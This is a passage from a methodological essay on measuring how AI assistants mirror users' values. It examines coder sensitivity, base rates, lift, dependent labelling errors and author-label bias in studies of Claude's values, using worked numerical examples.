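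That result would be misleading, because the deletion affects the smaller sample more. Suppose the cut-off is ten conversations, and take a value that accounts for one in every 60,000 mentions on both sides. It would occur about 20 times for Claude and stay on the list, but only about 8 times for users and drop off. A fair comparison would require rarefying Claude's mentions before applying the privacy filter, which only someone with access to the unfiltered labels could do.

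Rarefaction also can't repair a difference in coding rules. *Separating Sampling Bias From Abundance* (2026) uses it to compare methods of catching wild bees, reducing each comparison to the number of bees that the less productive method caught. This is a good way to find out which method yields more species for a given number of bees. But an ecologist who used nets in one meadow and traps in another couldn't use it to tell which meadow had more species, because some bees are easier to net and others easier to trap. Drawing equal numbers of AI and human mentions would likewise still compare values that the AI showed or stated with values that the human only stated.

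Anthropic avoided ever-growing lists in its July 2026 study by having the coder choose from 339 fixed values, so neither side can have more than 339 distinct values, however many mentions there are. But Anthropic made this list by merging the 3,307 AI values from the earlier study. If the coder used the same list for users, as Anthropic's description of the process suggests, the coder would have had no label for any value that only users express. This would make users look less diverse and more like Claude than they are.

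## What missed human values do to mirroring and divergence

If the coder overlooks a user's honesty in a conversation where the AI was also honest, the case counts as the AI introducing honesty instead of mirroring it. Such misses leave some statistics unaffected but can make others wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Values missed at random

The simplest case makes three assumptions. First, the coder never records a value for a user who lacks it, and records it for a fraction s (the sensitivity) of the users who have it. Second, which users the coder misses is unrelated to how the AI behaves. Third, the AI's values are coded without error.

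Suppose honesty matters to 400 of 1,000 users. The AI shows honesty in 60% of its conversations with those users and in 20% of the others. With s = 0.3, the coder records honesty for 120 of the 400.

| | True | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the value | 400 | 120 |
| of these, AI shows it too | 240 | 72 |
| Users without the value | 600 | 880 |
| of these, AI shows it anyway | 120 | 288 |
| Mirroring rate | 60% | 60% |
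| AI's rate when the user lacks the value | 20% | 33% |
| Contrast between the two rates | 40 points | 27 points |
| AI-introduced share of the AI's expressions | 33% | 80% |

The mirroring rate stays at 60% because the 120 recorded users are a random sample of the 400. P(A|H), the probability that the AI shows a value given that the user has it, is therefore unbiased, and so is the lift. The AI shows honesty in 360 of the 1,000 conversations, so its base rate is 36% and the lift is 60/36, or about 1.7, however many users the coder misses.

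The result is very different when we start from the AI's side. Among the 360 conversations in which the AI showed honesty, the user shared the value in 240 (67%), but the coder recorded it in only 72 (20%). This proportion, P(H|A), is multiplied by exactly s. The missed conversations are all counted as AI-introduced, so that share rises from 33% to 80%. A reader would conclude that the AI usually brings up honesty unprompted, although the user already cared about it in two-thirds of these conversations.

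The contrast shrinks because the group recorded as lacking the value now includes 280 users who have it. If h is the true share of users with the value, then:

recorded contrast = true contrast × (1 − h) / (1 − s × h)

The loss in measured contrast is small for rare values and severe for common ones. With s at 0.3, a true contrast of 40 points is measured as 39 if 5% of users have the value and as about 5 if 90% do. A value that nearly everyone takes for granted, such as accuracy, could therefore seem almost unrelated to what users want.

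Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when they train a classifier on data in which only some of the positive examples are labelled. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that an unlabelled example can be either a negative or a positive that the labelling process missed, so researchers have to assume something about the labelling or the data. The most common assumption, according to *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), is that the labelled positives are a random subsample of all the true ones. The mirroring rate is unbiased only under the same assumption. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that this assumption often fails, because the labelled examples may be the ones that are "more obviously positive".

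### Stated values as instructions

The values a user states are almost by definition the obvious ones, and many of them are also instructions. Someone who writes "keep it short" is telling the assistant what to do, as was the user who wanted concise product titles. An assistant trained to follow instructions will probably satisfy these users more often than users who would have liked a short answer but didn't ask for one.

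Research on personalisation supports this. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, gave language models long conversation histories from 100 invented users and tested whether the models' later answers fitted those users' preferences. Some users stated a preference outright and some mentioned it in passing. Others hinted at it through metaphor or emotion, or revealed it only through experiences they described over several conversations. The models did significantly worse as the preferences became more implicit.

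Models also pick up some implied preferences better than others. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), leading models were right about 49% of the time when the implied preference fitted a stereotype of the user, 42% when it was neutral and 33% when it went against the stereotype. The models seem to have relied partly on stereotypes to infer what users wanted. If the same is true of values, an assistant will mirror an implied value more often when the user fits the stereotype of someone who holds it.

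Neither study measured mirroring within a single conversation. Guo and colleagues also required the preferences in their study to be "value-free", so the size of the effect may not carry over to values like honesty, though the direction probably does.

The honesty example shows this effect if its true numbers stay the same but different users get honest replies. The AI now shows honesty to 90% of the 120 users who state the value and to 47% of the 280 who don't. The true mirroring rate is still 60%, since 108 plus 132 makes 240 of the 400 users, but the recorded rate is 90%. The recorded contrast is 61 points instead of the true 40, so it overstates the connection, whereas random misses would have understated it. The recorded AI-introduced share is 70%, still more than double the true figure.

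Missed values can also make the recorded mirroring rate too low, because people sometimes state a value when an assistant has ignored it. A user may ask for brevity only after receiving a long answer, or appeal to a value because the AI is refusing them something. Huang and colleagues found that when Claude expressed "ethical boundaries", users were disproportionately expressing "creative freedom" and "unrestricted expression", typically where Claude pushed back on potentially harmful requests. A novelist who gets ordinary help with a plot may value creative freedom just as much and never mention it, so the recorded rate for that value could well be too low.

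Missing a human value can only raise the AI-introduced share, whichever users are affected, because it can make a shared value look AI-introduced. As long as the coder doesn't invent human values, the recorded share is an upper bound, and the true share could be anywhere below it.

### False positives on the AI's side

Under the broad rule, some of the coder's inferences about the AI will be wrong. Suppose the coder also records honesty in 10% of the conversations where the AI didn't show it. In the version of the example with random misses, the figures change as follows:

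| | AI coded perfectly | AI coded with 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring rate | 60% | 64% |
| AI's base rate | 36% | 42% |
| Lift | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Contrast | 27 points | 25 points |
| AI-introduced share | 80% | 82% |

The false positives raise the mirroring rate but weaken the measured association between the two speakers. If the AI never showed a value, the coder would still report a mirroring rate of 10%. The base rate would also be 10%, so the lift would be 1, meaning no association.

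This calculation assumes that the coder's mistakes about the AI are unrelated to what the user said, which is doubtful when one coder reads both sides.

### Mirroring rates and base rates

Huang and colleagues list the ten values that Claude mirrors most often. Professionalism comes first. When users express it, the coder also records it for Claude 69.1% of the time. But the coder records professionalism for Claude in 22.9% of all conversations, so many of those matches would have occurred anyway. The lift, which is the first rate divided by the second, is about 3.

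The study's lists of common values and common pairs are enough to calculate mirroring rates for some values outside the top ten. Authenticity, for example, appears on the human side in 3.8% of conversations and on both sides in 1.65%, so its mirroring rate is about 43%. Claude's base rate for authenticity is 6.0%, so the lift is about 7. The same calculation gives a mirroring rate of 71% for professionalism, which matches the published 69.1% within rounding.

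| Value | Mirroring rate | AI base rate | Lift | AI-introduced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| professionalism | 69% | 22.9% | 3.0 | 95% |
| transparency | 55% | 17.4% | 3.1 | 97% |
| clarity | 49% | 16.6% | 3.0 | 93% |
| authenticity | 43% | 6.0% | 7.2 | 73% |
| thoroughness | 41% | 14.3% | 2.8 | 96% |
| accuracy | 39% | 5.3% | 7.3 | 90% |
| efficiency | 37% | 6.6% | 5.5 | 86% |

Accuracy and efficiency have the two lowest mirroring rates but rank first and third by lift, while professionalism drops from first to fifth. Claude mirrors self-compassion 68.2% of the time, almost as often as professionalism, but self-compassion isn't among Claude's ten most common values, so its base rate is at most 5.3% and its lift at least about 13. Claude sounds professional with all sorts of people, but it seldom expresses self-compassion unless something in the conversation calls for it.

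Base rates also complicate comparisons between models. Huang and colleagues report that Claude 3 Opus has lower mirroring percentages than the Sonnet models, and suggest that it might be trained to put intellectual standards above agreement. Opus mirrors professionalism 52.3% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 69.3%, but Opus also expresses professionalism less often, and the lift is 3.2 for both. For transparency the lift is 5.5 for Opus and 3.5 for 3.7 Sonnet, and for clarity it is 4.0 and 3.1. For authenticity Opus has the lower lift, at 3.3 against 7.2 in the main sample, which was mostly 3.5 Sonnet. These figures don't clearly show that Opus is less responsive to its users' values.

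The shares in the table's last column, which suggest that Claude introduced nearly all of these values, are upper limits. If the coder missed users' values at random, dividing the user-shared part by s, the fraction of users' values the coder caught, gives its true size, and the remainder is the AI-introduced share. For authenticity, the AI-introduced share falls from 73% to 45% when s is 0.5 and to 8% when s is 0.3. For professionalism, it falls only to 91% and 84%.

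Sensitivity probably varies between values, though, and people who want a professional reply may hardly ever say so. If the coder caught only 5% of these people, about 31% of users would value professionalism, which is not absurd, and the AI-introduced share would be about 7%. The published data are therefore compatible with Claude introducing either most of its professionalism or very little of it.

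### What adjusted residuals correct

Huang and colleagues were aware that raw percentages ignore base rates. In most of their charts of which values go together, they use a different statistic, the adjusted Pearson residual:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂))

O is the number of times two values occur together, and E is the number expected if they were unrelated. The two p's are the values' shares of all observations. If Claude expresses professionalism constantly, E is high for every pair that includes it, so professionalism no longer looks connected to everything. This solves the basic problem in those charts, but the published mirroring rates are raw percentages without this correction.

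A residual also measures how confidently we can rule out chance, which is not the same as how strong the association is. If two pairs of values have the same lift but one has four times the expected count, its residual will be about twice as large. For example, authenticity and accuracy have almost the same lift, but applying the formula to conversation counts gives authenticity a residual about 1.8 times as large because users express it more often. With hundreds of thousands of conversations, even weak associations can pass the significance threshold of 4.33. For comparison, the residual for Claude responding to "efficiency" with "efficiency" is 271.38.

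Missed human values distort residuals too. If the coder catches only a fraction s of them, O and E are both multiplied by s, and the residual for an uncommon value is multiplied by roughly the square root of s. At s = 0.3, the residual would be about 55% of what it would be if the coder missed nothing. If two values were equally strongly connected to Claude's behaviour, the one people are more reluctant to state would appear to have the weaker connection.

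For a few AI values, Huang and colleagues plot a simpler comparison between how often each human value occurs alongside the AI value and how often it occurs in general. Under-detection of human values makes both percentages too low, but if the misses are random, it lowers them by the same factor, so their ratio is still correct. This ratio, called the lift, is the same whichever speaker the calculation starts from.

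### How linguists measure alignment

People tend to pick up each other's way of talking, which researchers call accommodation or linguistic alignment. Those who measure it ran into the base-rate problem years before anyone coded the values of chatbots. If one person writes "the" and the other uses it in reply, this is hardly evidence of influence, because most people use the word all the time.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011), in *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, dealt with this by taking the probability that a reply contains a type of word when the message before it did, and subtracting the probability that any reply contains it. They calculated this separately for each of about 2,200 pairs of Twitter users, so that two friends who had always written alike wouldn't count as adapting to each other. Across 215,000 conversations, people adapted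 to each other on 13 of 14 word types, including articles, negations and tentative words like "maybe". The exception was second-person pronouns, probably because someone addressed as "you" replies with "I" or "me".

In the honesty example, the subtractive measure gives 60 − 36 = 24 points. Like lift, it doesn't change when the coder misses users' values at random, because neither figure depends on how many users the coder catches. But it ranks values differently from lift, with professionalism (46 points) again ahead of authenticity (37).

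Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank (2016), in *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*, showed why such rankings are unreliable. The subtractive measure can be rewritten as:

(1 − share of first messages with the feature) × contrast

For honesty, the score is 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. With the same contrast, the score would be 38 if 5% of users had the value and 4 if 90% did, even though the AI responds to the value just as strongly. The score also has a ceiling, because a speaker who already uses a feature in most replies has little room to use it more. For Claude's professionalism, the ceiling is 77 points.

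Lift has the same problem in reverse. Because a mirroring rate can't exceed 100%, the lift for professionalism can be at most 4.4, while the lift for authenticity can reach almost 17. Part of authenticity's lead in the table comes from this higher maximum.

Doyle and colleagues measured alignment in log-odds instead. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and they have no upper limit. Their model estimates how much a speaker's log-odds of using a word type rise when the partner has just used it, compared with when the partner hasn't. It pools information across pairs, which helps when two people have exchanged only a few messages. In simulations where the true alignment was known, the subtractive measure produced different estimates for rare and common words, while the new model's estimates were consistent. On real tweets, the new model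 detected an effect of social power on alignment that the earlier measure had missed.

A simple version of this approach for values divides the AI's odds of showing a value when the user has it by the odds when the user doesn't. This odds ratio is about 16 for authenticity and 8 for professionalism, so authenticity still ranks higher without the unequal ceilings. Huang and colleagues decided against odds ratios because they are unstable when data are sparse, but this matters less for values as common as these.

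Mixed rules are a bigger concern. The odds ratio depends on the conversations where the user lacks the value, and an explicit-only rule adds to that group users who have the value but didn't say so. In the honesty example, the true odds ratio is 6 and the recorded one is about 3.1. Linguists who count words avoid this problem because they can see whether a tweet contains a word. For values, lift and subtraction withstand random misses but depend on how common the value is. The odds ratio is less affected by how common the value is but is sensitive to misses. Reporting the counts themselves therefore makes sense, because readers can calculate all three measures from them.

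### Co-occurrence and influence

Even a perfectly measured association wouldn't show that the AI took the value from the user. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues distinguish accommodation from cohesion, which means only that two messages in a conversation resemble each other more than two random messages do. Mirroring in "Values in the Wild" is a kind of cohesion. In both that paper and Anthropic's July 2026 study, the coder labels the conversation as a whole, without recording the order in which values appear.

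Combining all of a speaker's turns, as such a design does, provides more data and can make estimates more precise. But it "ignores all temporal dependency", according to *Coordinating Chaos* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2025), a review of 25 ways to measure this kind of coordination. Researchers can then tell that two speakers were similar, but not whether one responded to the other or whether they grew more alike as they talked.

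Suppose the coder records "safety" for both speakers in a conversation about cleaning gutters. The user may have asked for a safe method and received one. Or the AI may have warned about ladders before the user asked how to secure one. The second case counts as mirroring even though the AI raised safety first.

Huang and colleagues say they often assume that the AI's values depend more on the user's than the reverse, because the user speaks first and the AI is there to help. This is a sensible default, but it is limited because many conversations continue after the first reply.

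*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) suggests that users and ChatGPT influence each other's wording. It applied the subtractive measure turn by turn to ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, using the same word lists for both speakers. In English, ChatGPT's average score for function words, such as articles and pronouns, was 0.068, about twice the users' 0.035. For common nouns it was 0.442, about three times the users' 0.141. ChatGPT also adapted more than its users in the seven other languages tested, but the users adapted about as much as people did in two collections of conversations between humans.

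The result for function words needs some caution, because the subtractive measure is sensitive to base rates. A long ChatGPT reply will contain nearly every kind of function word, which limits both scores, though not necessarily equally. Nouns are less affected, since most messages don't contain any given noun. But they depend on the topic, and an assistant can hardly answer a question about a contract without using the word "contract".

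A user who asks for help with a thesis may mention academic rigor, and the AI may write rigorously because theses are written that way. Litterer and colleagues call this confounding, where a common cause makes two speakers similar without either influencing the other. Confounding may also explain why Claude 3 Opus mirrored academic rigor in 64% of the conversations where users expressed it. Academic papers and other scholarly content were the most common task people gave that model, at 17.2%, so its high rate may reflect what a thesis requires as much as any training to value rigor. Comparing conversations about the same task would help separate these explanations, but Huang and colleagues could cross-tabulate only two features at a time.

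If researchers recorded the order in which values were expressed, they could measure influence in each direction, as Blevins did for words. Mixed rules would still bias the comparison. Suppose that when a user expresses a value, the AI's probability of expressing it in the next message rises 24 percentage points above its base rate, and that the AI's values have the same effect on the user. A coder who catches a random 30% of users' values would measure the AI's response correctly, at 24 points, but would measure the user's response as about 7 points, because the user's rate after the AI's message and the user's base rate would both shrink to 30% of their true size. The AI would appear to adapt to its users more than three times as much as they adapt to it.

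## When one coder reads both sides

The calculations so far assume that the coder's mistakes about the user are unrelated to its mistakes about the AI. This is doubtful in "Values in the Wild", because the same model produced both lists from the same transcript. If a mistake about one speaker tends to come with the same mistake about the other, the two will seem to share values when they don't.

### Errors that come in pairs

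Epidemiologists call such errors dependent, and surveys are a common source of them. *Work-life conflict and associations with work- and nonwork-related factors*, a Swiss study, relied on the same people's reports of both their health and the conflict between their work and private life. It warns that respondents who overreport both could create a false association, and that separate sources of information would have greatly reduced this risk.

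*A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* (Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold, 2020) formally defines errors in two variables as independent if, given the true values, the probability of any pair of recorded results is the product of their separate probabilities. Otherwise the errors are dependent. Whether or not they are dependent, errors are differential if the error rate for one variable changes with the true value of the other. Penning de Vries and colleagues showed the effect of such errors using data on 33,007 people who had had a heart attack. The odds of another heart attack within a year were about half as high for those taking statins (an odds ratio of 0.51). After the researchers added simulated errors that were both dependent and differential, the odds ratio was 1.03, which indicates almost no association.

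Dependent errors can also create an association. Suppose transparency matters to 200 of 1,000 users, and the AI shows it in 200 of the 1,000 conversations, regardless of whether it matters to the user. Two coders never miss transparency, but both wrongly record it for one in eight of the speakers who lack it. One coder makes these mistakes about each speaker separately. The other makes them about both speakers together, because in one conversation in eight, something such as a businesslike tone leads it to record transparency for both, whether or not it is present.

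| | True | Separate errors | Paired errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both speakers | 40 | 90 | 160 |
| User only | 160 | 210 | 140 |
| AI only | 160 | 210 | 140 |
| Neither | 640 | 490 | 560 |
| Mirroring rate | 20% | 30% | 53% |
| AI's base rate | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Lift | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |

Separate errors raise the mirroring rate but leave the lift at 1. According to *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, this is the only safe case, in which errors are independent and non-differential and there is no true effect. When there is a true effect, non-differential errors in a yes/no exposure make it look weaker on average, according to *Information bias*, a chapter from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency. Paired errors make the AI appear to respond to users' transparency when it does not.

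Checking each list separately can't show whether a coder's errors on the two sides fall in the same conversations, which is what matters here. Both coders record transparency for 300 users and for the AI in 300 conversations, with the same sensitivity and specificity on each side, so annotators would give them identical marks. The validation of "Values in the Wild" was too small to show whether errors coincided, because annotators rejected only one list of AI values and five lists of human values.

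Still, paired errors are unlikely to explain all of the mirroring in that study. The coder recorded authenticity for users in 3.8% of conversations, for Claude in 6.0% and for both in 1.65%. If the two speakers' values were unrelated, the coder must have recorded authenticity for both by mistake in about 1.5% of conversations. About two in five of the human authenticity labels would then be wrong, as would more than three in five of the human professionalism labels by the same calculation. Annotators rejected five of 80 lists, and they would probably have rejected more if that many human labels were wrong.

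Even a label that looks correct when checked against its message can be influenced by what the other speaker said. Several labels often fit a message equally well, and a coder who has read the whole conversation may choose the one that also fits the other speaker.

### How the prompts tie the two sides together

The AI-values prompt first directs the coder to places where the AI "endorses the user's values" and helps to achieve them. To do this, the coder must decide what the user values and then consider listing it for the AI. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* distinguishes errors that have a common cause from errors in one variable that influence how another is measured. The second kind can occur here, because a misreading of the user can directly affect the AI's list.

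Suppose a user asks for a blunt verdict on a cover letter because they have only ten minutes, and the AI gives one. The coder misreads the request as a sign that the user values honesty. It may then list "honesty" for the AI too, as a value the AI helped the user achieve. The coder lists the user's values and the AI's values in response to separate prompts, so it would have to make the same mistake twice, but the same model reading the same text could easily do that.

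The instruction is defensible, because an AI that finds someone a cheaper flight is acting on thrift in that conversation, and a catalogue of its values should probably include thrift. But mirroring then partly means that the AI did what the user asked. Neither the prompt for stated AI values nor the human-values prompt has such an instruction, and the human-values prompt never mentions the AI.

The AI's messages can still affect how the coder reads the user. In the foreign-exchange conversation, the coder justified its labels for the user partly by citing "their correction of the AI's more nuanced response". The user's religious conviction stood out because the AI had been noncommittal. Reading both sides can therefore make the speakers look more different as well as more alike.

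The same model also chose the words for both lists. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may cause bias, but suggest that Claude may understand the principles behind its own replies better than other coders would. The value prompts refer only to "the AI assistant", though Huang and colleagues say Claude is often recognisable.

A coder's fondness for certain words raises the lift only if it depends on the kind of conversation. A coder who writes "clarity" about everyone raises the base rate as much as the mirroring rate, so the lift doesn't rise. But users' "authenticity" appeared most often in conversations about marketing content, fiction and career materials. If marketing copy makes the coder think of authenticity whoever is speaking, the coder will tend to apply that label to both sides of the same conversations.

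### Support and mirroring

The definition of support makes mirroring likely, just as the definition of strong resistance makes it unlikely. The coder chose "strong support" when the AI "enthusiastically reinforces and builds upon the user's values", and it listed a value for the AI when the AI endorsed that value. These criteria are nearly the same, so a coder who applies both consistently will find more mirroring in supportive conversations. Part of the higher rate there therefore comes from the definitions.

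Annotators found a case of this during validation. The coder often chose "strong support" too readily when a user had asked for persuasive text, such as a social media post. Under the AI-values prompt, the coder also tends to credit the AI with values in text the AI writes on request. If a bakery owner says that authenticity matters to them and asks for a post about their bread, the coder may record strong support and list authenticity for both speakers, just because the AI wrote the post.

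Given these definitions, it's surprising that the mirroring rate under support is only 20.1%. An AI that reinforces someone's values should nearly always share at least one of them. The common values discussed earlier had mirroring rates of 37% to 69%, so the low overall figure probably comes from the thousands of rarer, more specific labels, which seldom match exactly.

The 0.0% for neutral acknowledgment already looked like an artefact, and it is even less plausible because chance alone should produce more matches than that. Six values are among the ten most common for both speakers. If users' values and Claude's were unrelated, clarity would appear on both sides in 2.2% × 16.6% = 0.37% of conversations. The same calculation summed over all six values gives about 1.4%. In the second sample's estimated 60,000 neutral conversations, these six values alone should therefore produce more than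 800 matches. A rate that rounds to 0.0% would mean at most about 30.

A neutral reply is defined as adding nothing to the user's values, which could lower the rate, but even strongly resistant replies reached 1.2%. The privacy filter isn't a good explanation either. Huang and colleagues extracted values separately for each type of response, so the filter may have removed more labels from the smaller groups, but the neutral group should be larger than the reframing group, which had a rate of 15.3%. They also found that Claude tends to show "objectivity" in neutral replies and mirrors it 62.6% of the time when users express it. The calculation may have treated neutral conversations like those with no user values, which also have a rate of 0.0%, but this is only a guess. The figure is best ignored either way.

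### Exact matches and near-synonyms

How often labels match also depends on how many there are. If a coder picks three labels for the user and four for the AI at random from a list of k equally common labels, the expected number of matches per conversation is 3 × 4 / k.

| Labels on the list | Expected matches by chance |
|---|---|
| 3,307 (AI values in the 2025 study) | 1 in 276 conversations |
| 339 (fixed list in the July 2026 study) | 1 in 28 conversations |
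| 5 (broadest categories in the 2025 study) | 2.4 per conversation |

Some labels are much more common than others, so chance matches are more frequent than they would be if all labels were equally common. Using a shorter list of labels also raises the raw mirroring rate, even if nobody's behaviour has changed, so raw rates from studies with different lists are not comparable.

A long list has the opposite problem, because it can hide agreement. When users express "self-reliance", Claude tends to show "user autonomy" and "personal autonomy", which don't count as mirroring. When users express "simplicity", the coder records "clarity" for Claude about 36% of the time. That is about as often as Claude mirrors efficiency, but the study treats clarity in these conversations as a value Claude introduced, unless the user expressed it as well. (Clarity is a more common label for Claude than efficiency,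 so the association is weaker, with a lift of about 2.2 against 5.5.)

The foreign-exchange conversation may also contain a match that the labels hide. The coder reasoned that the user seemed to value "religious authority", and that the AI showed respect for "religious authority" by recommending a scholar. But it then chose labels that don't match, such as "Islamic law adherence" for the user and "deference to expertise" for the AI. The user and the AI still disagreed about whether the trading was forbidden, so a match on religious authority wouldn't have meant that the AI took the user's side.

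Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes similar problems with Anthropic Insights, the current version of the tool behind "Values in the Wild". One topic can be split across several groups because Claude words its descriptions differently, and two runs on the same data produce different groupings. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

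These problems affect different values, so they don't simply cancel out. When a user names a value, the coder can apply that word to both speakers, but when nobody names it, the coder has to invent a label for each list, and the two labels may well differ. Exact matching therefore probably favours values with an obvious everyday name, such as honesty, over those that people describe in many ways.

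### Claude's warmth and users' moods

The Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford has studied how people feel while using Claude. Anthropic (2026) gave the lab and two other outside groups access to aggregate results from its usage data, and has published some early findings. People tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, to push back when it refused or disagreed, and to become more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric.

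The study covers about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote a fixed set of questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers never saw the conversations. One model thus judged both Claude's warmth and the user's mood from the same text. It isn't clear whether the coding rules for the two sides were comparable, because Anthropic's summary doesn't give the wording of the questions and the lab had not yet published its own write-up when the summary appeared.

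The finding could well be true. Friendly people may get friendlier replies, or a warm reply may cheer the user up. But paired errors would produce the same pattern. If a conversation is full of exclamation marks, the coder might rate Claude as warm and the user as happy even if they all came from one side.

Anthropic's guidance gives some reason to worry. According to the appendix, the tool's published accuracy figures come from questions about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic's original validation did not cover the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, which are the two things the Oxford finding connects. Anthropic also warns that when a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one even with very little evidence. For example, it might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running. If a user's messages reveal no mood,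 Claude could easily infer one from the tone of its own replies.

Anthropic removed one of the lab's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading results. The lab could read the WildChat conversations and test its questions on them, but some of the outside groups' questions that worked on WildChat failed on Claude's conversations.

In a second Oxford result, the relationships among users' states, such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment, closely resembled those in a separate study of everyday web browsing. This suggests that Claude's judgments of users' moods contain real information. It doesn't rule out paired errors, though, because the result doesn't cover how users' states relate to Claude's behaviour.

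The link between refusals and pushback is probably more reliable than the link between warmth and mood, because a refusal is usually easy to identify. But it is also less informative, since a user can hardly push back without something to object to.

### Whether the coder reacts to who is speaking

The value prompts also identify which speaker is human and which is an AI. Several experiments have tested whether this kind of information changes how a model judges the same text.

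In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) paired 30 exercises from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, with versions by GPT-4. They used an English translation of Queneau's book and asked 556 people and 13 language models which text in each pair better matched the intended style. Some judged the pairs without author labels, some with correct labels and some with the labels reversed.

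| Label on GPT-4's version | People chose it | Models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| AI | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Changing the label from AI to human made people 13.7 percentage points more likely to choose GPT-4's version, and models 34.3 points more likely. In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and the shift was 25.8 points. But *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that information about the source influenced people more than models when they judged logical fallacies.

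The models in Haverals and Martin's study are now old. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested three current ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model rated the writing in 90 AI-written texts from 0 to 10, and only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". All three models scored the texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename contained an AI's name instead of a person's. This is a much gentler test than choosing between two labelled texts, so the smaller effect doesn't prove that newer models are less biased.

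Some effects are also larger than the averages suggest. On four texts that Popov had written without AI, Claude gave higher scores on average when the filename included an AI name, while the other two models gave lower ones. For one of those texts, a passage from a book, Claude's average score varied by as much as 0.85 points depending on the filename. If value coding is biased in a similar way, subtracting a fixed amount from one side won't correct it, because the bias depends on the text.

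Claude coded its own conversations, so it may also have favored its own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of bias in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models choose story ingredients from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, so that writing style couldn't reveal which model had made a selection. The models then rated the selections on four criteria, using a seven-point scale. Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own selections once the researchers had accounted for quality, judge strictness, and two judges that barely distinguished between selections. But when the researchers described a selection as "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model", its average scores on the four criteria rose by 0.29 to 0.57 points, regardless of which model had made it.

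This is mildly reassuring for "Values in the Wild", because the value prompts didn't tell Claude that it was reading its own messages. But Claude may still have recognised them by their style, which Chae and colleagues deliberately removed from the texts in their own study.

All of these experiments asked for judgments of quality, whereas a value coder has to decide what a message expresses. The closest evidence comes from the models' explanations in Haverals and Martin's second experiment. The researchers compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two texts with the labels reversed. When a model cited rule-following both times, its argument favoured a different text after the reversal in 30% of cases. When it cited clarity both times, this happened in 9% of cases.

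In the exercise written in Cockney, a London dialect, models praised the translator's phonetic spellings as authentic when they believed a person had written them, but one model called the same spellings "caricatured" when it believed an AI had. A value coder could likewise see "authenticity" in a user's slang and miss it in an AI's, even when applying the same rule to both.

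## When user values serve as a statistical control

Human values that the coder misses can matter even when a study doesn't compare users with the AI. Anthropic's July 2026 study compared Claude across three models and 20 languages. It used users' values only as a control, so that Claude wouldn't look warmer in one language just because the people writing in it wanted more warmth. Whether the control works depends on how many of those wishes the coder caught.

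### Four axes

The study covers 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which the task called for subjective judgment. They date from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's news article on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The sample drew equally on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and on the site's 20 most common languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked each of the 339 values on the fixed list as present or absent in every conversation.

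Because 339 yes-or-no answers per conversation are hard to compare, Anthropic looked for values that tend to appear together and combined them into axes. For instance, Claude's warm replies were often encouraging and positive but less often rigorous and accurate, so one axis runs from warmth to rigor. Another runs from deference (accommodating what the user wants) to caution (guarding against harm), and a third from depth to brevity. The fourth runs from candor about Claude's uncertainty to "execution" (giving a polished and confident answer).

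Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. They would capture only about 1% if all 339 values varied equally and independently, so they reflect real patterns, but they leave most of the variation between conversations unexplained. The two ends of some axes also aren't true opposites. The Decoder points out that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution.

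The table gives each model's average position on three of the axes, in standard deviations (σ) from the average of the whole sample.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | 0.14σ deference | 0.09σ deference | 0.24σ caution |
| Warmth or rigor | 0.17σ warmth | 0.10σ rigor | 0.07σ rigor (calculated) |
| Depth or brevity | 0.14σ brevity | 0.08σ brevity | 0.23σ depth |

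On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leaned toward candor and Opus 4.6 toward execution.

The calculated figure for Opus 4.7 is about 0.07σ, slightly behind Opus 4.6, which doesn't quite match Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.7 leans the most toward rigor. The calculation relies on the three models having contributed equally to the sample, so their averages on each axis should add up to about zero, as they do on the other two axes in the table.

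All these differences are small. The widest gap in the table is 0.38σ, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution. If conversations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. Anthropic also calls the differences between models small relative to the variation across conversations.

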